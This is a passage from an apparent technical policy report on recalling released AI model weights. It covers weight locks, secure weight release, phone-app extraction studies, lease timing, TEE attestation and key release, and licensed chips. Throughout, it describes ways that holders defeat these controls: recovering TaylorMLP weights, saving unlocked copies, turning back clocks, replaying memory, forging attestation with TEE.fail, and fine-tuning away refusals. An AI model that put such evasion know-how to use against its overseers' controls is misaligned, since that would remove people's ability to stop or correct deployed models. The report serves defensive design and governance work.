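Even a safeguard that met the formal aim would not address one of the main reasons for recall, the discovery of a fault after release. The developer has to decide what to block before it publishes the weights. TAR needs examples of the harmful material, Henderson and colleagues assume a known task, and a data filter needs a list of subjects. None of them helps if the model turns out to misread drug dosages or encourage self-harm, because the developer did not know to block those behaviours.

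A safeguard against one danger also does not address a different danger discovered after release. Suppose a developer filters out knowledge of dangerous viruses, and a year after release somebody finds that the model is unusually good at attacking the control systems of power stations. Even if the virus safeguard is intact in every copy, it has no effect on the new problem. The developer can train a corrected version, although it may have to retrain from scratch if it uses filtering again, and people who don't want the correction will keep the old file.

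A fixed safeguard also has to withstand attacks invented after the developer trained it. The developer of a downloaded model cannot do what Anthropic did with Fable 5 and impose a new classifier on every user. An attacker can keep the file for years and try each new method, with cheaper hardware and help from newer models. A test at release therefore covers only the attacks known at the time, and the developer should expect the safeguard's resistance to decline.

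A developer can respond to what it learns after releasing a model's weights only if it keeps some control over them. Usage locks, which make the weights depend on a secret key, are one attempt to provide that control.

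## Weights that need a key to run

A usage lock is a change the developer makes to the weights before distributing them, so that the model works badly or not at all without a secret key. Anyone can download the locked file and run it on ordinary hardware, but only people with the key get good answers. To recall the model, the developer would stop giving out keys. However, most locks unlock the whole model at once, and anyone who has unlocked it can keep the unlocked copy.

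### Locking the weights themselves

The simplest lock is a password in the prompt. *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* (2025) describes a model that answers general, coding or maths questions only when the right password comes first. The design assumes that attackers can send any prompt but cannot control a secret on the server, so it suits hosted models better than downloaded ones. People who have the weights can remove a password lock by fine-tuning. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier tests in which a few examples were enough to recover locked abilities.

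ADALOC, a lock from November 2025, alters the weights instead. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free*, start from the observation that a small share of a network's weights does much of the work. The developer locks a trained model in three steps:

1. For each neuron (a group of weights that together compute one number), add up the sizes of its weights, ignoring plus and minus signs. In each layer, select the 5% of neurons with the largest totals.
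2. Record the position i and value v of every weight in those neurons. This list, κ = {(i, vᵢ)}, is the key.
3. Set all of those weights to zero and distribute the result.

An authorised user restores the original model by writing the recorded values back. The key is therefore a missing part of the model, which makes it large. For a model with 8 billion weights stored at two bytes each, 5% of the weights take up about 0.8 gigabytes.

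Wang and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect the locked model to fail. If the developer zeroes the largest weights in each of L layers, removing a fraction α of each layer's weights, an upper limit on how much the model's outputs vary is multiplied by (1 − α)^L. A model whose outputs hardly vary cannot distinguish between inputs. But with 12 layers and α at 5%, the limit falls only to 54% of its original value, so the main evidence is experimental. When they locked BERT, a language model, its accuracy at sorting news stories into four categories fell from 87.2% to 25.3%, about the same as guessing.

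ADALOC's main advance is that the lock survives updates. Developers normally fine-tune all of a model's weights, which can teach a locked model to work without its missing values. With ADALOC, the developer trains only the weights in the key, then sends authorised users a new key. The locked file on their machines stays the same.

Wang and colleagues compared ADALOC with three older locks on ResNet-152, an image-recognition network. They locked a version that recognises handwritten digits, then adapted it to CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories.

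| Lock | Digits, without the key | CIFAR-100, with the key | CIFAR-100, without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvParams | 10.62% | 87.35% | 87.01% |
| NNSplitter | 10.00% | 87.35% | 86.20% |
| CoreLocker | 10.00% | 87.35% | 76.26% |
| ADALOC | 10.00% | 88.88% | 1.02% |

Random guessing scores 10% on the digits and 1% on CIFAR-100, so all four locks worked at first, but only ADALOC still worked after the update. Training so few weights sometimes lowers accuracy. On a test of sentiment in tweets, the language model DeBERTa scored 66.2% with ADALOC and 74.5% with ordinary fine-tuning.

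There is less evidence that ADALOC resists attack. Wang and colleagues let an attacker fine-tune the locked model on up to 20% of the relevant data, and the attacker's model scored at most 26.6% on CIFAR-10, a similar collection with ten categories. This looks like a weak attack, because a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training set is 10,000 labelled pictures, which should be enough to train a new network to a much higher score. Wang and colleagues did not test models that generate text, or attackers who use knowledge of how ADALOC chooses the key.

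The update method also limits recall. Because 95% of the model never changes, an old key still works with it. A developer that discovers a fault can send cooperative users a corrected key, but anyone who saved the old one can restore the faulty version. Wang and colleagues leave key revocation to future work.

### Running a model without receiving its weights

In secure weight release, the developer transforms the weights into another set of numbers that gives the same answers, and publishes only the transformed version. Users can run it on their own machines without sending private data to the developer, and the transformation is meant to prevent them from working out the original weights.

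*Taylor Unswift* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known scheme, TaylorMLP, which is designed to run slowly. It replaces some of the weights with the coefficients of a Taylor series, a sum of simple terms that approximates a more complicated function. Adding terms makes the answers more exact but takes more computing. Llama-3-8B took 4.3 times as long to produce each token when it used enough terms to keep its average test score at 44.0%. A company could try the slow version on its own data, then apply to the developer for the original weights if it wanted to use the model on a large scale.

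Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes*, set out what "secure" ought to mean here. Let W be the original weights, W′ the released version, Run′ the procedure for running W′, and A any attacker with realistic computing power. The sign ≈ means "close enough for practical purposes", and ε is a negligibly small probability. Leaving out the scheme's own keys, which TaylorMLP does not use, the three properties are:

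- **Weight recovery.** The attacker cannot work out the original weights: Pr[A(W′) ≈ W] ≤ ε.
- **Efficient inference.** The attacker cannot get the model's answer to an input x more cheaply than by running the slow version: Pr[A(W′, x) ≈ Run′(W′, x)] ≤ ε for every A that costs less than Run′.
- **Indistinguishability.** The developer trains two models, W₀ and W₁, on the same data, picks one by a coin toss b, and releases its transformed version. An attacker who sees both originals cannot tell which one the developer used: 2 · |Pr[A(W₀, W₁, W′) = b] − ½| ≤ ε.

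Preventing weight recovery is the weakest of these requirements. Someone who can recover W can compare it with W₀ and W₁, which defeats indistinguishability. They can also run W at full speed, which defeats the requirement on efficient inference as long as the recovery takes little compute.

TaylorMLP failed even the weakest requirement. Its designers had tested whether people could reconstruct the weights by training on data, but Yang and colleagues showed that the weights can be calculated directly from the published coefficients. In six models with between 125 million and 13 billion parameters, they recovered more than 99.7% of the protected weights to within 1% of their true values. Recovering the weights of the largest model took less than ten minutes on a computer without a graphics processor. They also warn that a developer cannot easily change schemes after a break like this, because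 users already have the vulnerable version.

A scheme with all three properties would still not make a model recallable, because the user can keep W′ and run it indefinitely, though slowly. Secure weight release protects the developer's ownership of the original weights, but a developer that also wants to stop the model needs another mechanism.

### What an authorised user can keep

When a bank with a valid key uses a locked model, its computer has to combine the key with the locked weights and carry out the same calculation as the unlocked model. The bank's staff control that computer, so they can save the combined weights to a disk and then run the model without the key or the developer's permission. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI models on phones, lists this as an open problem for every method of disguising a model.

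Cryptographers have reached the same conclusion about software in general. In *Secure Software Leasing* (2020), Ananth and La Placa introduced the idea of a software lease that leaves the user unable to run the program after returning it. Broadbent, Jeffery and colleagues state in *Secure Software Leasing Without Assumptions* (2021) that this is impossible with ordinary digital information, because nothing can prevent a user from keeping a copy. They get around the problem by using quantum information, which in general cannot be copied, but only for a narrow class of simple functions that are nothing like a language model.

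That argument applies to software that people can run on any input without asking. A developer could instead require separate permission for every input, so that a saved copy would be useless for new questions. In *OML*, Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024) examine how to do this. Someone with a copy could delete a separate permission check, so the check has to be inseparable from the model's calculation. They prove that this is possible if a very strong form of program scrambling, called indistinguishability obfuscation, exists for the kind of model in question, but nobody has made such obfuscation practical for large models.

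Fully homomorphic encryption is closer to use. It lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The holder's machine would run an encrypted model and get an encrypted answer, which only the developer could decrypt. After a recall, the developer would refuse to decrypt any more answers. But Cheng and colleagues say this kind of computation is often 1,000 to 100,000 times slower, so an answer that now takes one second would take between 17 minutes and 28 hours. The developer would also see every answer, which removes much of the privacy that people want from running a model locally.

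Even a perfect lock of this kind would leak through its answers. Cheng and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions, an attacker can train a close imitation after collecting about

N = C · (d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

authorised answers. Here d measures the model's complexity, ε now stands for the error the attacker will tolerate, δ is the chance that the imitation misses that target, and C is a constant. This is distillation again, and the developer can prevent it only by limiting how many answers each user gets.

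### How well phone apps protect their models

Phone apps offer the best evidence of how well software protection works in practice, because their developers have been putting models on other people's devices for years. *NeuroDeX* (2025) reports that Sun and colleagues found in 2021 that 41% of apps with machine learning did not protect their models, and that 66% of the protected ones could still be extracted. If both figures refer to apps, an outsider could take models from about 80% of the apps.

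Later tools do more than copy the model file. *NeuroDeX* reports that one of them, DeMistify, automatically extracted models from apps and got 82.73% of them to run. *THEMIS* (2025) describes a tool that adds an ownership mark to a model inside a finished app, without the developer's help. It first has to rebuild the model in a form it can modify. It succeeded with 327 of 403 apps from Google Play, or 81%. Huang and colleagues attribute the failures to protections against repackaging an app and to unfamiliar decryption methods. The tool was meant to help owners, but an attacker who could rebuild and modify a model in the same way might remove an expiry check.

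These studies measured different things, so they don't show whether protection has improved since 2021. They also include many apps whose developers made little effort to protect their models. Better methods exist, but they offer only partial protection and add overhead. Huang and colleagues report that DynaMO, which disguises the model, cut the share of weights an attacker could extract from 98.76% to 52.52% but used 28% more memory. MMGuard ties a model to a particular app, so a stolen copy gives poor answers elsewhere. It protected 37 of 43 apps automatically and added about 0.4 seconds to their start-up time. However, its checks run inside the app, where the phone's owner can study and alter them.

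### Expiry dates and online checks

A developer can build an expiry date into the program that runs the model. The program checks the device's clock and does not run after that date. This needs no internet connection, but the developer cannot make the date earlier after release. If a fault appears two months into a one-year term, the model keeps running for another ten months.

With an online check, the program must get permission from the developer's server, either at every start or when a key lease runs out. The developer recalls the model by refusing permission. If renewal dates are spread evenly, a lease of length T gives a recall time of T/2 on average and T at most, so with seven-day leases, half the copies would stop within three and a half days. Shorter leases make recall faster, but a brief server failure can then stop every customer's model. If the developer goes out of business,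 its customers lose the model permanently unless somebody else can issue keys.

Cooperative holders would mostly have stopped using a recalled model anyway, so the check saves them some work and catches copies they had forgotten. But they have to keep their machines connected and risk an outage, and they may find the model harder to adapt. TaylorMLP, for instance, was meant to block a common fine-tuning method that needs the original weights.

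The best reason to use a lease is that some holders are inattentive, but a lease works only while they use the developer's program. If a colleague has converted the decrypted weights to another format, or fine-tuned them and saved the result, that version never expires.

Unwilling holders can turn back the clock, remove the check, or save the opened weights while their key is valid and publish them.

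An invented example shows how much this affects R, the share of copies that survive a recall. Suppose cooperative holders have 70% of copies, inattentive holders 25% and unwilling holders 5%. A recall notice might stop 85% of the first group's copies, 10% of the second's and none of the third's, leaving 38% of all copies running. If a lease stopped 95% of the copies in the first two groups, about 10% of all copies would still run, half of them held by unwilling holders. That would be a large improvement if the recall were for an ordinary fault, but a recall for a dangerous capability would still fail because unwilling holders could keep using it.

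### Where a software lock is worth having

Software locks are strongest before the developer has given anyone a key. A developer could send an encrypted model to thousands of machines a month before launch, continue testing, and publish the key only if it found no faults. Otherwise, nobody would have a decrypted copy. Ordinary encryption of the whole file is better for this than ADALOC, because it reveals none of the weights and its key is only a few dozen bytes long. ADALOC makes more sense when protected hardware holds the key, because only 5% of the weights then have to fit inside the hardware.

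A lock can also support staged access. El Feghali and colleagues trained models that work normally for everyone as published but gain extra abilities when a key rearranges about 5% of their weights. In one test, the key unlocked 400 invented biographies that the public version could not recall at all. Fine-tuning the public version on half of the biographies revealed none of the others, and a partial key was almost useless until it was more than 90% complete. The training overhead can be as low as about 5%.

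These models were small, with 180 million and 650 million parameters, and the attacks targeted memorised facts. A skill such as writing malicious code might be easier to recover, because an attacker can teach it with new examples. The key for the larger model is smaller than 13 kilobytes, so it is easy to send to an approved laboratory but also easy to leak. A leaked key would unlock every published copy, and the developer could not change the key for copies people had already downloaded.

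For companies that offer a model to the public, a financial deposit can make up for some of a lock's weakness. Cheng and colleagues propose that such companies report each use and lose their deposit if they break the agreement. Inspectors send secret fingerprint prompts to the public service and check whether the company reported them. If the company hides a fraction α of its use, inspectors who send n independent prompts will catch it with probability 1 − (1 − α)^n. With a tenth of use hidden and 50 prompts, the probability is 99.5%. After a recall, any fingerprint reply would show that the company was still running the model. Inspectors would not be able to detect private use, and the company could try to remove the fingerprints.

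Expiry dates are also useful for previews and trial versions, which might otherwise stay in a product for years after the developer stopped fixing them. The developer should warn users well before the date and tell them what will happen when it arrives. If a model stops without notice during a hospital's night shift, the interruption may do more harm than the old version would have.

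## Encrypted weights and remote attestation

Software locks fail against unwilling holders because the weights must be made readable on the holder's own computer, where the holder can save them. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to prevent this. It is a protected part of a processor that encrypts a program's memory with keys that the operating system and administrators never receive. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that a TEE separates who runs a chip from who secures it and who controls the data. For a sealed model, which a customer can run but not read, the customer runs the chip, a manufacturer such as Intel or NVIDIA secures it, and the developer controls the weights.

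### From encrypted file to running model

NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes the procedure for a customer's data centre in 12 steps, which come down to these six:

1. The developer encrypts the weights, signs the software that will run them, and sets the conditions for releasing the key. It keeps the key on a server and sends the customer the encrypted file.
2. The companies that supply the software and run the machines register the approved values, which are hashes of the approved programs and firmware along with the required settings.
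3. The customer's machine starts a confidential virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer inside the TEE. As it starts, the processor measures the software by computing hashes of what it loads.
4. The software asks the key server for the key, and the server replies with a nonce, a random number it has not used before. The processor and the GPU (the chip that does most of the model's arithmetic) sign reports that are tied to this number, so nobody can reuse an old report.
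5. The server checks the signatures. Each chip has a private signing key, and a chain of certificates leading back to the manufacturer confirms that the key belongs to a genuine chip. The server then compares the measurements with the approved values. It refuses a machine with unexpected firmware, a disabled security feature or a revoked certificate.
6. If everything matches, the server sends the key over an encrypted channel that ends inside the TEE. The software decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts answering requests.

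A large model's weights must stay protected as they move between chips. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes a system that encrypts the connections between the main processor and each GPU, and between the GPUs themselves.

NVIDIA's procedure ends once the model is running. The developer can refuse the key the next time the model starts, but the model may run for months without a restart. To recall a running copy, the developer has to add a key lease that the software must renew at regular intervals. The key server repeats its checks before granting each renewal.

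When the developer recalls the model, the server stops renewing the lease. The software finishes or abandons its current work, erases the key and the decrypted weights, and stops. The customer still has the encrypted file but cannot use it, and the developer can reverse the recall by issuing a new lease. The customer cannot delete the expiry check, as it could with a software lock, because the altered program would have a different hash and the server would not give it a key.

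### What attestation proves

A valid report proves that a genuine chip, in a known configuration, loaded known software when the environment started. This confirms that a particular machine is running the approved version with its expiry check in place. It also makes a recall easier to verify, because if the protection has held, every sealed copy must have stopped by the time the last lease expires, even on machines the developer has lost track of.

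The attestation report does not prove that the approved software is free of flaws, since a hash only identifies a program. It also does not normally show where the machine is or who can open its case. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 analysis by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, gives an example. Google publishes the firmware for its confidential virtual machines, and anyone can run it on their own hardware and get an Intel report that looks the same as one from Google's data centre.

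Attestation also doesn't show the developer how the customer is using the model. NVIDIA's design for customers' data centres deliberately hides inputs and outputs from the model's developer. A hospital would want this, but it means the developer cannot see whether someone is using the model to write malicious code or collecting its answers for distillation. Anthropic could count suspicious exchanges with Claude because they passed through its own service, but the developer of a sealed model would get no such warning.

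The developer can still control which safeguards run. If the measured software includes a filter for harmful requests, the customer cannot get a key after removing it, whereas people can remove a filter from an open-weight model and keep using the model. The developer can also refuse renewals until the customer installs a better filter, much as Anthropic imposed a new classifier on Fable 5's users. A daily limit on answers would slow distillation. Attestation can confirm that the filter and the limit are in place, but not that the filter catches harmful requests the developer never sees.

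The software could also send the developer summaries of how people use the model. But in NVIDIA's design, the customer controls what operational data the system may log or keep, so the developer would have to negotiate for these summaries in the contract.

### How long a lease lets a copy run

Suppose a lease lasts for a time L and each copy renews at intervals of r, receiving a full new lease each time. If the developer recalls the model by refusing all further renewals, a copy that has just renewed can run for another L, while one that was about to renew has L − r left. Recall therefore takes between L − r and L, with an average of L − r/2 if renewals are spread evenly.

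The same calculation shows how long a customer can manage without contact. If the connection fails just after a renewal, the model runs for L, but if it fails just before one, the model runs for only L − r. The customer can count on no more than the shorter time. The two quantities are therefore linked:

longest recall time = guaranteed offline time + r

With a 7-day lease renewed daily, a recall takes up to 7 days and the customer can work offline for at least 6. Renewing more often brings the two figures closer together, but the longest recall time cannot be shorter than the guaranteed offline time. A developer that wants a faster recall has to give its customers less protection against outages.

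If a machine is connected, the developer can answer its renewal request with a signed stop order. The software then stops at once, even if its current lease has days left. The signature prevents someone on the network from shutting down a hospital's model with a forged order.

| Lease length (L) | Renewal interval (r) | Longest recall time without a stop order | Longest recall time with a stop order, if the machine stays online | Guaranteed offline time |
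|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1 day | 30 days | 1 day | 29 days |
| 7 days | 1 day | 7 days | 1 day | 6 days |
| 7 days | 7 days | 7 days | 7 days | None |
| 24 hours | 1 hour | 24 hours | 1 hour | 23 hours |
| 1 hour | 5 minutes | 1 hour | 5 minutes | 55 minutes |

Stop orders work well for cooperative and inattentive holders, whose machines keep checking in. An unwilling holder who hears of the recall can disconnect the machine and keep running the model until the lease expires. For a dangerous capability, the developer should therefore quote the full lease length, L, as the recall time, even if most copies would stop much sooner.

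The same arithmetic applies when the developer's own key server fails. If it is down for a time X between L − r and L, the share of copies that stop is

(X − (L − r)) / r

With a 24-hour lease renewed every hour, a key server failure lasting 23 hours stops no copies, one lasting 23 and a half hours stops half of them, and one lasting 24 hours stops them all. The developer can reduce this risk by running a second key server elsewhere or by letting another company issue leases too. To recall the model, every issuer would then have to stop renewing leases, since any one of them could keep it running.

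Some customers have no outside connection. Google Distributed Cloud, which runs Google's services on customers' premises, includes a version for such "air-gapped" sites, according to NVIDIA. Staff there would have to carry each renewal request out and bring the signed lease back. If they did this every 30 days with a 60-day lease, a delivery could be up to 30 days late, but a recall could take two months. The lease would still help with an ordinary fault that the developer could also warn the customer about, but it would be far too slow for a dangerous capability.

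### Keeping time inside the enclave

The software also needs a reliable way to tell when the lease has run out. The holder can turn back the machine's ordinary clock. The developer can put a signed time in each renewal, but this proves only that it is now that time or later. The holder can stop later signed times from arriving by disconnecting the machine.

The software therefore needs a counter in the protected hardware that advances at a known rate and that the machine's operator cannot slow or reset. The software should count each lease from when it requested the renewal. If it counted from when the reply arrived, a holder could obtain a 7-day renewal, hold back the reply until the old lease had almost expired, and gain nearly a week.

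Restarts are also a problem if the counter resets to zero when the power fails. The software then cannot measure how long the machine was off, so it should not run again without a new lease. A customer that lost both power and its network connection in a storm could not restart the model, even with six days left on the lease. The offline times in the table therefore assume that the machine stays on. A protected clock with its own battery would remove this problem.

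A holder might also try to revive an expired lease by restoring an earlier copy of the machine's memory. The hardware needs to detect this, but *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that manufacturers removed some protection against such replays when they moved TEEs from personal computers to servers. The developer could instead limit the number of answers a lease allows, which would not require a clock. But a holder could leave part of the allowance unused for months, and the count would need the same protection against replay.

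### Sealed models on customers' premises

Several companies supply commercial models in this way. Google and NVIDIA announced in 2025 that Google's Gemini models would run in customers' own data centres, with protection for both the model and the customer's data (NVIDIA's announcement mentions patient records and classified government information). NVIDIA says Gemini was available there in preview on its Blackwell GPUs by April 2026. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists two more examples: the speech-recognition company Deepgram keeps its models' weights encrypted on customers' premises, and the AI developer SpaceXAI works with Dell to protect its weights on Dell systems.

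These companies present the technology mainly as a way to keep weights and customer data confidential, so a buyer or regulator should not assume that it includes a recall mechanism. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* comes close to a recall drill, since it covers disabling key release in an emergency. But a copy that already has its key could keep running after key release is disabled. The test should therefore include a running copy and record whether and how quickly it stops.

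Operators also have a lot of engineering to do. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes this technology as a way for developers to run closed models on hardware they do not own. AI and security experts consulted through interviews and a workshop ranked it fourth in importance among ways to make AI more secure, but the paper also describes a substantial gap between demonstrations and working systems. The industry has no common standard for attestation, and operators are unsure how to investigate an incident when they cannot look inside the protected environment. The second problem could slow a recall, because the developer may have to diagnose a fault without seeing the conversations in which it appeared.

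In *Separating Intelligence from Inference*, Vinjam and Narukulla (2025) propose extending the idea to personal computers and office workstations. When a customer registers a device, its security hardware generates an attestation report. The developer's server checks the report against the manufacturer's certificates and issues a licence containing the model's key. The key is encrypted so that only that device can decrypt it, so a copy of the files would not work on another machine.

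As described, this licence stops copying but does not allow a recall, because it has no expiry date or renewal. Vinjam and Narukulla count it as an advantage that local models keep working when the vendor's service fails. A developer could add a lease that needs regular renewal, but the customer would then rely more on the vendor's service.

For personal computers, the proposal accepts a TPM, a small security chip that can store keys and sign measurements but cannot run a large model. After the chip releases the key, the decrypted weights have to sit in the computer's main memory, where its owner may be able to read them. *Tessera (2026)*, a design for small devices, addresses this by keeping the weights encrypted in main memory and decrypting them only inside the AI processor.

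Two other parts of Vinjam and Narukulla's proposal would help with a recall. The developer could send only the weights that an update changes, which by their estimate would cut the download by 95% to 98% for a minor safety fix. The download for a 140-gigabyte model would then be 2.8 to 7 gigabytes, so even a customer with a slow connection could install a replacement quickly. The device would also sign a record of each answer, including the model's version and a hash of the text. After a recall, the customer could use these records to find work that the faulty model had produced.

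### Fine-tuning without seeing the weights

Many customers expect to adapt a model repeatedly. Wang and colleagues cite a study of organisations that were trying out AI models in 2024, which found that 44% of them depended on regular updates, in many cases every week or every month. To fine-tune a sealed model, the customer has to use a training program that the developer has approved and the processor has measured, because an unapproved program could write the weights to a disk. Gekker and colleagues therefore argue that fine-tuning needs the same protection as ordinary use.

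The customer would send its examples to the TEE, where the approved program would train a new version and encrypt it under a key that the developer's server controls. NVIDIA describes a similar marketplace, where customers lease a base model and fine-tune it on protected machines. A recall would disable the fine-tuned versions along with the original, as it does with hosted fine-tuning.

The developer may not know what the customer has trained the model to do, because the examples are confidential. Someone could fine-tune away its refusals inside the TEE. The approved program could run safety tests on each new version and save only those that pass, though the tests might miss a problem in an unusual subject. *PAL*M (2026)* describes a way to attest properties of operations on large models. A customer might use something similar to prove how it produced a version without revealing the training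 data.

Sealing still rules out much of what people do with open weights. Customers cannot merge the model with another, compress it with their own tools or study its internal workings unless the developer has approved a program for doing so. Performance engineers also have less information, because NVIDIA's GPUs disable their detailed profiling tools in protected mode to prevent leaks, as Asad and Grunseid note.

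### The cost in speed

In tests, protection slows a well-configured system only slightly. Chrapek and Copik (2025) tested NVIDIA's H100 GPUs in *Confidential LLM Inference*. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto (2026)* reports figures for two sizes of Meta's Llama model. Asad and Grunseid tested the newer B200 GPUs by running the same work on the same machine with and without protection.

| Source | Hardware and task | Loss of speed |
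|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and Copik | H100, answering requests | 4–8% |
| *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* | Confidential processor and GPU, Llama with 8 billion parameters | Under 7% |
| *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* | Confidential processor and GPU, Llama with 70 billion parameters | Near zero |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200, answering requests, well configured | About 1–3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200, answering requests, standard software settings | 30–40% |
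| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, training | 10–13% |

Protection barely affects the GPU's own calculations. The slowdown occurs mainly when the processor sends encrypted instructions or data to a GPU, and when GPUs exchange encrypted data. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, each instruction took about 12 millionths of a second longer. A simulated model that sent about 181 instructions separately at each step ran 2.4 times slower with protection on. Bundling the instructions cut the slowdown to 4%.

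This also explains why large jobs slow down less. *EnclaveX (2026)* reports that on H200 GPUs the overhead is high for short inputs and small batches, and falls as both grow and the GPU spends more of its time calculating. A busy bank would therefore notice the slowdown less than a small office that sends one short question at a time.

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in the technology, but they published the slow results along with the fast ones. They did not measure how long attestation or starting a protected machine takes. Startup time may matter to customers who often switch machines on and off, while a daily renewal should add very little. Even the worst slowdowns they measured are small compared with those of homomorphic encryption.

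### Attacks on the protected environment

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* notes that TEEs have moved towards very low overhead, partly by giving up resistance to physical attacks from people who can open the machine. That trade-off is reasonable in a large cloud company's data centre, where guards and access controls keep strangers away from the machines. It is riskier for a sealed model on a customer's premises, because the customer may be the person the developer needs protection from.

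In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company van Schaik disclosed a physical attack called TEE.fail. Chuang and colleagues found that hobbyists with access to a machine could carry it out with less than $1,000 of equipment, whereas earlier work had put the cost of similar equipment at about $170,000. The researchers extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines, which let them sign false reports. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation while running GPU work with no TEE protection, and extracted signing keys from protected programs on AMD's latest server processors.

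These results undermine the protocol for releasing a model's key. A customer with a stolen attestation key could send the developer's server a report that appeared to come from a protected machine. The signature would be valid and the measurements would match, so the developer would see nothing unusual, and the server would send the model's key to a computer whose memory the customer could read.

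Intel and AMD both replied on 28 October. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says its products are not designed to resist physical attacks of this kind. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position and adds that AMD plans no mitigations. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it cannot fix the memory encryption in existing processors with an update. The weakness will therefore last as long as those machines stay in use. *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is unrealistic as of 2026, partly because an older design that resisted such attacks has been discontinued.

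Manufacturers do fix some flaws. In December 2025, AMD released updates for a different attack that required physical access, even though it considered the attack outside its commitments (AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*). After a researcher extracted a key from one of Intel's older processors, Intel said in April 2026 that the researcher had physical access to machines without the latest mitigations (Intel, 2026). A key server can refuse such machines if the manufacturer's reports show that they are out of date.

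Some attacks do not require physical access to the machine. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed a software-only attack in April 2026 that could let a malicious cloud host read and alter protected memory on AMD systems and forge attestation reports. Manufacturers can often fix software flaws with updates, but a holder who exploited one before the update would already have the weights.

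Developers can reduce the physical risk by controlling where the machines are. Chuang and colleagues report that some TEE users now check that a machine is in a secure cloud data centre, or release secrets only to particular processors known to be in secure places. Intel has also published a scheme, Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which a machine's operator signs a statement that it controls the machine. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes this as the most important near-term development, although the tools to use it had not been released when the analysis appeared.

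An endorsement is only as trustworthy as the operator that signs it, and a customer that runs its own data centre would be vouching for itself. The developer could require an independent data centre to house the machines, so that the customer could use the model privately but not open the hardware. This would be much safer, but would not suit a customer that needs the model on its own site.

### Why an extraction is permanent

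Once extracted, the weights are an ordinary file that can be used without a lease. Giving each customer a different encryption key does not limit the damage, because every key decrypts the same model. The manufacturer can revoke the compromised certificate and the developer can refuse to renew leases, but neither step affects the extracted copy.

The risk therefore grows with the number of sites. Suppose that each site has a 1% chance of a successful extraction in a year, independently of the others. With n sites over t years, the chance of at least one extraction is

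1 − 0.99^(nt)

With 100 sites, the chance of at least one leak is about 63% after one year and 95% after three. The 1% annual risk per site is invented, and real risks are not independent, since a newly discovered flaw may affect every site with the same processor. But the calculation shows why a developer should limit the number of sites for a model whose leak would be dangerous, even if the developer trusts every customer.

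An early recall reduces the risk, because an encrypted file left on a disk is of little use once the last lease has expired and the software has erased its keys. Someone who later breaks the TEE cannot get a key from a server that has stopped issuing them. Vinjam and Narukulla's licence lacks this advantage because the encrypted key stays on the device, and a flaw discovered years later might let the owner decrypt it.

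When the problem is an ordinary fault, such as bad dosage advice, a sealed model with a lease is almost as easy to recall as a hosted one. Nearly all copies would stop within a known time, and few customers would attack their own hardware to keep using a faulty model. When the problem is a dangerous capability, the developer has to assume that a holder who is unwilling to give up the model will attack the hardware. Keeping the machines in independently guarded data centres is the best protection available now, though purpose-built devices that resist physical tampering might eventually make customers' own premises safer.

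## Chips and devices that enforce permission to run

A sealed model is only as secure as the hardware it runs on, and the makers of today's server chips do not promise to resist a customer who attacks them physically. Engineers have therefore proposed hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are functions built into a chip or device that enforce rules about its use. People often discuss these as a single idea, an off-switch for AI, but there are three different designs:

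- A licensed chip does no work unless an authority keeps renewing its licence.
- An approved-model chip runs only the models on an authority's list.
- A sealed device holds one model's weights, does all the model's calculations internally and never releases the weights.

The table shows what each could do in a recall. It lists a model fixed in silicon separately because this kind of sealed device has no key to cancel.

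| Design | What the permission covers | How to recall one model | Effect on other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed chip | All use of the chip | The authority cannot; it can only stop the whole chip | Stops too |
| Approved-model chip | Each model separately | The authority removes the model from the list | Continues |
| Sealed device with an expiring key | The model inside | The developer stops renewing the key | None; the device does nothing else |
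| Model fixed in silicon | Nothing, unless the designer adds a lock | Someone collects or destroys the device | None |

The start-up Taalas has built a chip with a model fixed in silicon. The other designs are still proposals or early prototypes.

### Chips that need a renewed licence

In January 2024, researchers at two American organisations, RAND and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposed offline licensing, in which an AI chip stops working unless it has an up-to-date digital licence. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, worked out a version that could run on existing chips:

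1. The chip's owner sends the chip's identification number to a regulator, by email or through a website.
2. The regulator signs a small file containing that number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work.
3. The owner loads the file. The chip's firmware, its built-in software, checks the signature and confirms that the licence is for this chip. It also records the licence number, so that the owner cannot use the same licence twice.
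4. The chip counts down the cycles as it works. At zero it halts until the owner loads another licence.

The chip itself never needs an internet connection. The licence in Petrie's example allows 10^15 cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use up in just under seven days.

The allowance measures work, not time, so an owner could save licences for later. Someone with four unused weekly licences could keep a chip running for a month after the regulator stopped issuing them. Petrie suggests that, before issuing new licences, the regulator ask for signed evidence that the owner has used up the old ones.

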